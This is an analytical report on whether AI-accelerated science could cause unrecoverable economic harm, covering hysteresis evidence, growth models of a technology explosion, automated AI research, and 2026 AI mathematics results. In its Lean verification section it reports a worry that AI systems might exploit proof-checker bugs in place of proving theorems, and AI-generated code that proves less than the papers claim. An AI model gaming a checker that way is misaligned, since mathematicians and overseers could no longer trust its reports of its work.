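# Whether AI-driven scientific discovery could do economic damage that cannot be undone

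## The claim and what it means for an economy not to recover

AI-driven scientific discovery means using artificial intelligence to do some or all of the thinking in research, such as proving a theorem, proposing a compound, designing an experiment or interpreting the results. The heads of the leading AI companies expect a great deal of it. The research group MIT FutureTech, which is more cautious, collected some of their predictions in *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a golden era of discovery within ten years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of "the discovery of all of physics".

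Most discussion of AI-driven scientific discovery is about its benefits, but a smaller part is about one way its speed could do harm. The claim is that AI could make research so fast that somebody finds something ruinous, people use it before firms and governments can react, and the damaged economy never gets back to where it was. This could happen without anyone intending it. The discovery might be a weapon, an industrial process with a disastrous side effect, a way to break systems everybody depends on, or a product that wipes out a country's livelihood.

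### The five steps

The claim is easier to test in pieces:

1. AI speeds up discovery.
2. Some discovery can do ruinous damage.
3. People put it to use fast.
4. The response comes too late.
5. The economy does not return.

This division into steps is original to this report. Writers who worry about fast progress and those who doubt it mostly argue about only one or two of the steps.

The conclusion follows only if all five hold. If the first fails, a ruinous discovery may still happen, but AI will not have made it happen sooner. If the second fails, faster discovery is harmless. If the third or fourth fails, someone has time to ban the discovery, patch the vulnerability or build a defence. If only the fifth fails, the economy suffers a disaster, possibly a terrible one, but recovers.

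A sequence of steps like this is less likely to be completed than any one step is to happen. If the five steps had probabilities of 70, 30, 50, 40 and 20 per cent, to use invented figures, the probability of all five would be their product, 0.84 per cent. Putting every step at 80 per cent gives 33 per cent, so the method does not always produce a low answer, but a high answer requires high confidence in every step.

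Multiplication is only correct, though, if each number is conditional on the steps before it. The figure for step four has to be the chance of a late response given that a ruinous discovery exists and is already spreading, not the chance that governments are slow in general. Estimating each step in isolation can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, everything moves fast, institutions are brittle, and every step has a 90 per cent chance. In the second, every step has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who averages over the two worlds will put each step at 50 per cent and the whole chain at 3 per cent. The right answer is just under 30 per cent, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

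AI that speeds up discovery may also help an economy recover, by speeding up the search for remedies and the rebuilding. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers a scenario in which GDP grows by 10 to 20 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, an economy that had lost half its output would regain its old size in five years, provided that whatever drove the growth had survived.

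Faster discovery in step one brings the danger forward but does not by itself increase the total risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks whether one of them is a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it. Faster research means faster drawing. If each major discovery had a one in a thousand chance of passing steps two to five, a decade with ten such discoveries would carry a risk of about 1 per cent, and a decade with a hundred would carry nearly 10 per cent. But a hundred discoveries spread over a century would carry the same total risk as a hundred in a decade. Speed increases the total only if it makes each discovery more likely to pass those steps, and the most obvious way is through step four, by leaving less time between a discovery and its consequences.

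*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) takes a similar position. It argues that human decisions and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. It does not argue that faster progress would be worse overall than the usual pace. It compares the situation to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

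### Level, growth rate and path

Economists use at least three tests of recovery, and the choice matters a good deal. *Real Output Costs of Financial Crises* (2012) applies all three to a single crisis:

| Recovery means that | Time taken | Output lost, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| output regains its pre-crisis level | 2 years | 10% |
| growth regains its pre-crisis rate | 2 to 3 years | 10.1% to 22.4% |
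| output regains its pre-crisis trend | 6 to 7 years | 38.1% to 51.4% |

The lower figure in each range uses growth over the three years before the crisis as the normal rate, and the higher figure uses growth over the ten years before it. The same crisis looks roughly four to five times as costly on the last test as on the first.

The three tests rest on a distinction between two kinds of damage. A level effect is a drop in output after which growth continues at its old rate. A growth effect is a fall in the growth rate itself. If an economy where output per person grows by 2 per cent a year loses 10 per cent of that output and then resumes its old growth, it regains its former level in a little over five years but stays 10 per cent below its former path permanently. If output never drops but growth slows from 2 per cent to 1, the shortfall against the old path exceeds 10 per cent after eleven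 years, reaches 39 per cent after fifty, and keeps widening. Any lasting growth effect therefore eventually outweighs any level effect short of total loss, even if output never falls in any year.

Economists usually call the dependence of output on past shocks hysteresis. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2020), a review of the evidence, cites work by Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers, who found that roughly two-thirds of recessions led to lower output afterwards or even to lower growth. Lower growth is the worse case and is called super-hysteresis.

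These findings contradict the older view that an economy returns to its previous trend after a recession. Milton Friedman compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board, which springs back after being plucked down. Cerra and Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008) found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant one after financial crises. In a sample of 190 countries, the lasting loss averaged about 5 per cent of output after a balance of payments crisis, 10 per cent after a banking crisis and 15 per cent when both struck together. Their later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), extended the result to all types of recession. Growth returns to its normal rate, but it does not rise above that rate for long enough to bring output back to its old path.

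Friedman's string model still has defenders. *The shape of business cycles* (2023) reports that deeper downturns lead to stronger cyclical recoveries, with about 0.8 of a point regained for each point lost. Part of that result comes from the method, because a statistical filter that draws the trend through the data tends to show output returning to that trend. The study therefore also compares medium-run forecasts made before and after each recession, and finds that some recessions lowered the trend by almost as much as they lowered output.

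The dispute over ordinary recessions matters here mainly because it affects what "recover" means. In what follows, an outcome is unrecoverable if damage keeps output per person from returning to its earlier level or path for at least several decades. The path test is too broad if taken literally. Cerra and Saxena found that Sweden permanently lost output after its banking crisis, yet nobody considers Sweden a ruined country. A shortfall against the old path therefore supports the claim only if it is far larger than the 5 to 15 per cent that financial crises already cause. The path must also be the one from before AI speeds anything up, because otherwise a country that merely missed a boom would count as damaged.

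The test of level is much harder to fail. An economy that lost half its output per person would need thirty-five years to return to its former level if it grew by an ordinary 2 per cent a year, and ten years if it grew by 7 per cent. Whether the fifth step holds therefore depends heavily on how fast a badly damaged economy can grow and whether anything keeps it from growing at all.

### How large a loss, and whose

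Bostrom gives the most explicit threshold for ruin. He defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade. As a share of population, the death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The fall in GDP would be larger than any on record. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less and recovered most of the loss within a few years.

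Bostrom chose the threshold to identify harm bad enough to justify remedies that many people would hate, such as pervasive surveillance or much stronger world government. He thought that harm well short of extinction could justify them. He also describes a stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the harm is extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's future. An economist who asks about recovery has reasons to choose a different threshold.

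Devastation in Bostrom's sense can be temporary. A world that lost more than half its output for twelve years and then regained it would have suffered devastation, yet it would have recovered. A smaller loss can add up to more if it never ends. Losing half of output for ten years amounts to five years' worth of output. A permanent loss of 10 per cent reaches the same total after fifty years, and the total then keeps growing. This comparison understates the harm of the short, deep loss, because it counts a pound taken from a starving household the same as a pound taken from a comfortable one, but it does show that losses of less than half can also be serious. Deaths need a separate count, which Bostrom gives them, because output per person captures them badly. If a plague leaves machines and farmland intact, output per survivor may even rise, and nobody would call that a recovery.

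One place can also be completely ruined with little effect on world totals. If a country that produces 2 per cent of world output permanently lost half of that output, the world total would fall by 1 per cent, less than it gains in a normal year. Bostrom gives an extreme case: the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had no part in inventing them. It is just as easy to mistake a local loss for a global one, and Bostrom warns that ruining one city is not the same as ruining a civilization. Evidence of a regional loss bears on the world economy only if something would spread the damage to other regions.

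An unrecoverable outcome, in the sense used here, concerns what an economy can produce, so a painful transition is not enough to qualify. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he fears an underclass of people who are out of work or on very low wages. He also thinks the same changes would be excellent for economic growth. Both can be true, because average output per person does not measure how output is distributed. For a worker whose trade disappears at fifty, the loss may well be permanent, but a government that wanted to compensate such workers would have more resources to do so if the economy had grown.

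### Fast progress or slow spread

Writers on AI fall roughly into two camps on the early steps. The first expects AI to compress decades of progress into years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that, once AI systems can collectively match human researchers, a century of technological progress will follow in under a decade, which they call a technology explosion. They accept that experiments and equipment would slow it down, but don't think they would prevent it. Amodei expects a similar compression. After discussing specific dangers, he adds a category for problems he can't yet identify that would result from the general speed-up of science and technology.

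The second camp expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about AI as "normal technology", compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe four stages in reaching the full effect: the new method, the product, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations.

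The two camps disagree mainly about step three, and less than one might expect about how capable the systems will become. Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast does not depend on progress stalling, so how impressive a new model is does not count for or against it. Amodei grants that adoption takes time but thinks this will only cause a delay, since start-ups will either help slow firms adopt AI or replace them. Neither side bases its case on step five, for which the useful evidence comes from economic history.

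Ten cases bear on the five steps:

| Case | Step | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model | 1 | Whether a flood of AI research effort would be enough for a century of progress in ten years |
| Mathematics and theoretical physics, 2025–2026 | 1 | How far AI has sped up research that needs no laboratory |
| Materials science and chemistry | 1 | How much of the gain remains when somebody has to make and measure the result |
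| Early nuclear physics | 2 | Whether a discovery could be ruinous by its nature, and whether scientists could tell beforehand |
| Synthetic indigo and nitrate | 2 and 5 | Whether an ordinary, useful invention can ruin the regions that lived by the older product |
| Software flaws and broken encryption | 3 and 4 | Who moves first when using a discovery takes almost no time |
| Electric motors and AI in firms | 3 | How long a powerful technology takes to change production |
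| Self-expanding industry and molecular manufacturing | 2 and 3 | Whether machines that build machines could remove the usual delays |
| The ozone treaty and the 2026 proposals to slow AI | 4 | How quickly governments can act together against a technological danger |
| Germany and Japan after 1945 | 5 | Whether economies come back from very great destruction, and what they need in order to do so |

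## The model that predicts a century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the fullest argument that AI will speed up discovery. It measures research effort, meaning the thinking that goes into research, in equivalent human researchers. It argues that human research effort grows slowly and AI research effort grows very fast, so once the two are about equal, the total will start growing at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse then put that total into a standard equation from growth economics to derive their technology explosion. Many of the important assumptions are in the paper's footnotes.

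### How fast research effort grows

Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1930, doubling roughly every eighteen years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI research effort could grow by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. They cite GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, a doubling about every eleven weeks.

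They say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human research, a figure that comes from dividing AI's annual growth rate of 2,400% by the human rate of 4%. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort still grows about 80 times faster.

Even growth this fast is hard to notice while AI does only a tiny share of research. If AI effort began at a thousandth of human effort and grew 25-fold a year, total research would be about 2 per cent larger after one year, about 60 per cent larger after two, and more than sixteen times its original size after three. The forecast therefore covers the ten years after AI catches up with human researchers, whenever that happens, not the ten years from 2025.

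For that later decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two scenarios. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up AI research. Each year, algorithms still improve 2.5-fold and the hardware for running models still doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, AI does speed up its own improvement, and the 25-fold annual growth continues for all ten years.

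### Two reasons why more research brings less and less

Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, because researchers find the easy ones first. Economists call this "fishing out". MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of technological progress stayed about the same. Researchers also duplicate each other's work more when there are more of them at one time, which is called "stepping on toes".

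The idea production function, the equation that turns research into technology, includes both effects:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much research effort is duplicated. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple to double the pace. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

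MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in setting λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. A hundredfold increase in research effort then makes progress only about thirty times faster, and each time technology doubles, the same proportional gain takes about nine times as much effort. The forecast therefore already includes severe diminishing returns.

The right value of λ for AI is uncertain. Economists have some evidence that it exceeds 0.5 for human researchers. It may be closer to 1 for AI, because some of the apparent duplication among human researchers could actually be a decline in average ability as the profession grows, since the ablest people go into research first. If a company runs another million copies of a model, each copy is as able as the first.

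### How much research a century takes

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, c · R^λ · A^(−β). If research effort grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/β. With n at 4 per cent, that rate is 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies A by about 3.5 over a century.

The paper measures A by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. "A century of progress" in the model therefore means that the economy becomes about 3.5 times as productive, whatever inventions produce the gain.

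Now let research effort grow at a much faster rate, r, for ten years. Rearranging the equation puts technology on one side and research on the other:

d(A^β)/dt = β · c · R^λ

Adding this up over time gives the total growth of A^β. Over the fast decade it grows by the factor on the left of the next equation, and over a normal century by the factor on the right. A century in a decade requires the two to be equal:

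1 + (n/r) · (e^(10λr) − 1) = e^(100λn)

β has dropped out. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, the fast decade achieves less, but so does the normal century that sets the target. Only λ and the normal growth rate matter. Solving for r, with n at 4 per cent, gives the growth in research effort that the decade requires. The last column uses the same equation to show what the conservative scenario would deliver:

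| Value of λ | Growth in effort required over ten years | Growth required per year | Progress in ten years if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | about 900-fold | 2.0-fold | 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 220 years |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a lower requirement, a 600-fold increase in research effort, with λ at 0.75. The calculation, given in a footnote, assumes that research effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, just enough to make progress ten times as fast immediately, and then grows by 40 per cent a year, ten times the normal rate. After ten years, research effort is about 620 times its starting level.

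That shortcut is too generous in two ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the jump on the first day gives the decade a head start, and they report that a numerical calculation requires about one doubling a year, or 1,024-fold growth over the decade. Compounding is the other problem, because ten years at 40 per cent multiply research effort by 29, while a hundred years at 4 per cent multiply it by 50. In the continuous version used for the table, one doubling a year produces about eighty years of progress instead of a hundred.

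The discrepancy does not weaken their argument. Their conservative scenario has research effort growing ten-million-fold, more than 350 times the largest requirement in the table. They say this would bring over three hundred years of progress, and the table's 280 is close enough. The margin is so large that anyone who accepts the equation and the growth rates has to accept the conclusion. The dispute is over whether ten million times as much thinking would produce ten million times as much research.

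### Experiments, equipment and waiting

Somebody also has to build the apparatus, run the experiment and wait for the result. Amodei gave a useful list of such limits in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024):

- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a more or less fixed rate, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- Some fields are short of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators produce only so much evidence for choosing between them.
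- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits, through laws, clinical trials and plain reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits that no intelligence can remove, such as the speed of light.

Amodei thinks intelligence can eventually get around many of these limits, for example by finding a test in a dish that replaces one on live animals. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, even though biology involves a great deal of waiting. That is roughly the same speed-up as MacAskill and Moorhouse predict.

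In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse build part of the objection into the equation. They divide research into thinking and physical inputs (equipment and manual work), and give thinking a weight of 70 per cent because labour accounts for about that share of research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to grow about 43 per cent faster to compensate. They therefore raise their requirement from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Applied to the table's 2,700-fold, the same formula gives about 80,000-fold. Growth in the conservative scenario is still well above that.

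But this formula assumes that enough extra thinking can compensate for any shortage of equipment. Economists have other formulas in which it can't. If the 70:30 split stays the same but thinking replaces equipment only half as readily (an elasticity of substitution of one half instead of one), unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of equipment raises research effort to at most 3.3 times its starting level. Progress then becomes at most two and a half times as fast, and only more equipment can raise that limit.

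Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth, even for AI research, where companies keep good records of what they spend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to estimate how far researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other was inconclusive.

In another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to conceding the point. They suppose that a growing population of AI researchers first does the work that can run in parallel, until almost everything left has to wait for some experiment. Progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort, far more slowly than in their main equation. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, about thirteen times. That is still above the tenfold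 target, but the calculation doesn't account for fishing out. Once fishing out is included, they write, the case "no longer seems clear". They nevertheless keep to their forecast in the main text, for three reasons.

Most importantly, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat overall progress as an average across fields, so the slowest ones don't hold back the rest. They argue that even if medicine and high-energy particle physics made no progress, enough progress could come from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and the parts of biology that rely on simulation. Laboratory sciences could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

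They also expect abundant AI thinking to make far better use of scarce equipment. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. The rewards would attract money for more laboratories, which people and later robots could run. Machines that build more machines, the basis of the industrial explosion, would further ease the shortage of equipment. Finally, they point out that AI researchers could think faster than a human brain, be expert in many fields at once, and work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

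This last point does the least to answer the objection, because it is about better thinking and the objection is that research won't be short of thinking. The point about better experiments is stronger and has some support from biology. Amodei argues that much of the field's progress comes from a small number of broadly useful tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. But nobody has measured how much faster a laboratory science would go if its researchers always chose the best next experiment, and the extra factor of ten is only a guess at how much the physical limits would slow research.

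The argument from averages is the strongest because it holds even if no laboratory speeds up. If four-fifths of research continued at its normal pace, the remaining fifth could still raise the average to ten times normal by going 46 times as fast. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse caution in a footnote that a sector whose productivity rises quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, so its later gains may count for less.

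The risk of ruinous discoveries, however, depends on which fields advance, and an average doesn't show that. Ten years could bring a century's worth of total progress while chemistry advanced by only an ordinary decade, if the rest came from mathematics and software. A dangerous new compound or industrial process would then arrive no sooner than usual, but a way to break encryption might arrive much sooner, since finding one may not require a laboratory.

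### Whether AI will match human researchers

The fast decade begins only when AI adds as much to research as a second human research workforce would. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this likely within two decades and possible well within one. They relied mainly on trends in computing and on test results, including the best models' success on PhD-level science questions. They warned that a model that answers such questions well is still far from able to replace a researcher.

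By late 2026 there was more direct evidence, most of it from AI companies' own work on AI. The fullest recent statement of the case is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days, which the company calls the level of an automated research intern.

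Both companies are describing their own products, and neither figure amounts to parity. If 26 per cent of the work were also 26 per cent of the effort, it would be like adding one AI researcher for every three people. The true equivalent is probably lower, since companies have good reason to hand over the easiest tasks first. The 26 per cent figure also covers only one company, in a field where results often come back quickly and the work involves no handling of chemicals. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is more impressive than the level, but a single jump is little evidence of where the trend will stop.

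GovAI explains why these authors take such figures seriously. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, and those AI researchers could then build better successors. The authors think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of AI progress into months or less. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they call this far from certain and name several things that could prevent it, including limits on computing power and the time training runs take.

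CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two ways to read the same developments. Some observers see the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Spreadsheets also help people design the next spreadsheet, but that effect fades almost at once. The question is whether AI's effect on AI research is strong enough to keep growing.

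Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing. They estimate that if AI companies did 1 per cent more research, their algorithms would become about 1 per cent more efficient, since research inputs and efficiency have both been tripling each year. That would raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, by about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself only if this better model then adds more than 1 per cent to research effort, which means each point on the index has to add at least 15 per cent (1 divided by 0.065).

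One point is roughly the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, the authors compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI made little difference to engineers' productivity at the start of that period. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points.

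On this evidence, AI research was not yet accelerating itself in the strong sense. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough, and they think the effect of each point is probably rising. For example, they note that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. But even AI research depends heavily on experiments. They cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. Nearly all the rest went on experiments, so more AI researchers may just end up waiting for the same chips.

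A weak loop counts against MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, but they gave a self-sustaining loop only about an even chance, and their conservative scenario doesn't depend on one. The conservative scenario assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold every year even though training runs stop growing. However, according to Cunningham and colleagues, recent work by Hans Gundlach and others shows that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, with gains of about 2.5-fold a year for the biggest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If training runs stopped growing, the gains from better algorithms might therefore fade as well.

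If algorithms stopped improving, only the yearly doubling of hardware would be left, and research effort would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years. With λ at 0.75, the equation then gives about eighty years of progress if only thinking matters, and a little under fifty if equipment stays fixed and has its 30 per cent weight. Either would be extraordinary for a decade but less than a century of progress, and neither estimate allows for the possibility that experiments limit progress more severely. The assumption that algorithms would stop improving may be too pessimistic. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models, and they might find other methods if they had to work within a fixed limit.

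Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will become very good at improving its own algorithms without improving as quickly at other work, because algorithms are easy to test automatically and most other work isn't. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could solve long-standing problems in mathematics, they suggest, and perhaps lead to new materials through computational chemistry, while progress stayed sluggish in fields where checking an answer is slow or messy. This unevenness brings back the problem of averages.

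## AI in mathematics and theoretical physics, 2025–2026

If AI speeds up research anywhere, it should do so first in mathematics and theoretical physics, which need no laboratory. Computers can also check many mathematical answers. In a little over a year, AI systems went from finding papers that a specialist had overlooked to supplying key steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

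### From old papers to open problems

An early claim of original mathematics by AI was mistaken. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature well and found solutions that other people had already published.

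By February 2026, AI models could do some research mathematics with help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) mentions a collaboration with physicists on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for a gluon amplitude, a quantity used to calculate how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. Another OpenAI model proved the formula, and the physicists verified it. OpenAI also tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that their authors had already solved. It judged at least five of the model's answers probably correct, and changed its mind about a sixth after outside mathematicians looked at it. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI thought that a university department in the right fields could have solved many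 of the problems in a week.

In May an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures. He had conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane stays below n^(1+ε) when n is large. The disproof means that for some fixed ε there are arbitrarily large arrangements that exceed this limit. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed from the work, including one that disproves another conjecture.

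The ten advances, announced in August, came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory. Finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 in computing. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, but OpenAI says the model produced the mathematical arguments.

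### The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Over the next 26 years mathematicians solved only one of the seven.

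On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a singularity can form in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI had started work only a week earlier, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at a cost of "millions of dollars". The AI system produced the proof after people chose the problem and paid for the search.

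Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them, and whether their private work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had contributed. OpenAI said it had not accessed their data for the proof. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared different.

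Whoever is right, the dispute affects how much we can learn about speed from the week of work. A rumour that a famous problem has been solved is valuable because it makes a search costing millions look worthwhile. The search took a week, but OpenAI did not have to spend years finding out which problem could now be solved.

### How Lean checks a proof, and what it leaves unchecked

Few people could have read all these proofs, so mathematicians rely heavily on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and rejects any proof with a gap. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the code, and however many failed attempts came before it.

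Proofs written in Lean can be checked extremely fast. On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes a separate check on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 21 November he had compiled all 175,187 files and run them through Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel had also checked the nearly 1.5 million items on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

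Lean's kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one that people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that fails to exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This error would soon be noticed because nobody could prove the false version, but an error that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous.

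Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition behind it. For the Riemann hypothesis that was simple, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. It is harder when the library lacks the definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of this very long theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support translating mathematics into Lean but fear that doing it as fast as possible would do lasting damage.

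Lean also can't confirm that the code matches the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and found that they differ. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Similar doubts apply to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, which Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes as solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Fewer than half came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without code because of a sign error. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960,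 but its code proves only a corollary. By mid-November nobody had tested the whole collection systematically, although Xena's author had no reason to expect failures.

The kernel can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when powerful AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen none do so unless asked. He built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. Kernel errors are now a much smaller worry than errors in theorem statements.

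### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for how quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the primes stray from that formula about as little as possible. Almost nobody doubted it, and mathematicians had proved many other results by assuming it was true.

Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he wrote, and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

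At the end of November the proof was very probably correct, but nobody could fully explain it. Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand.

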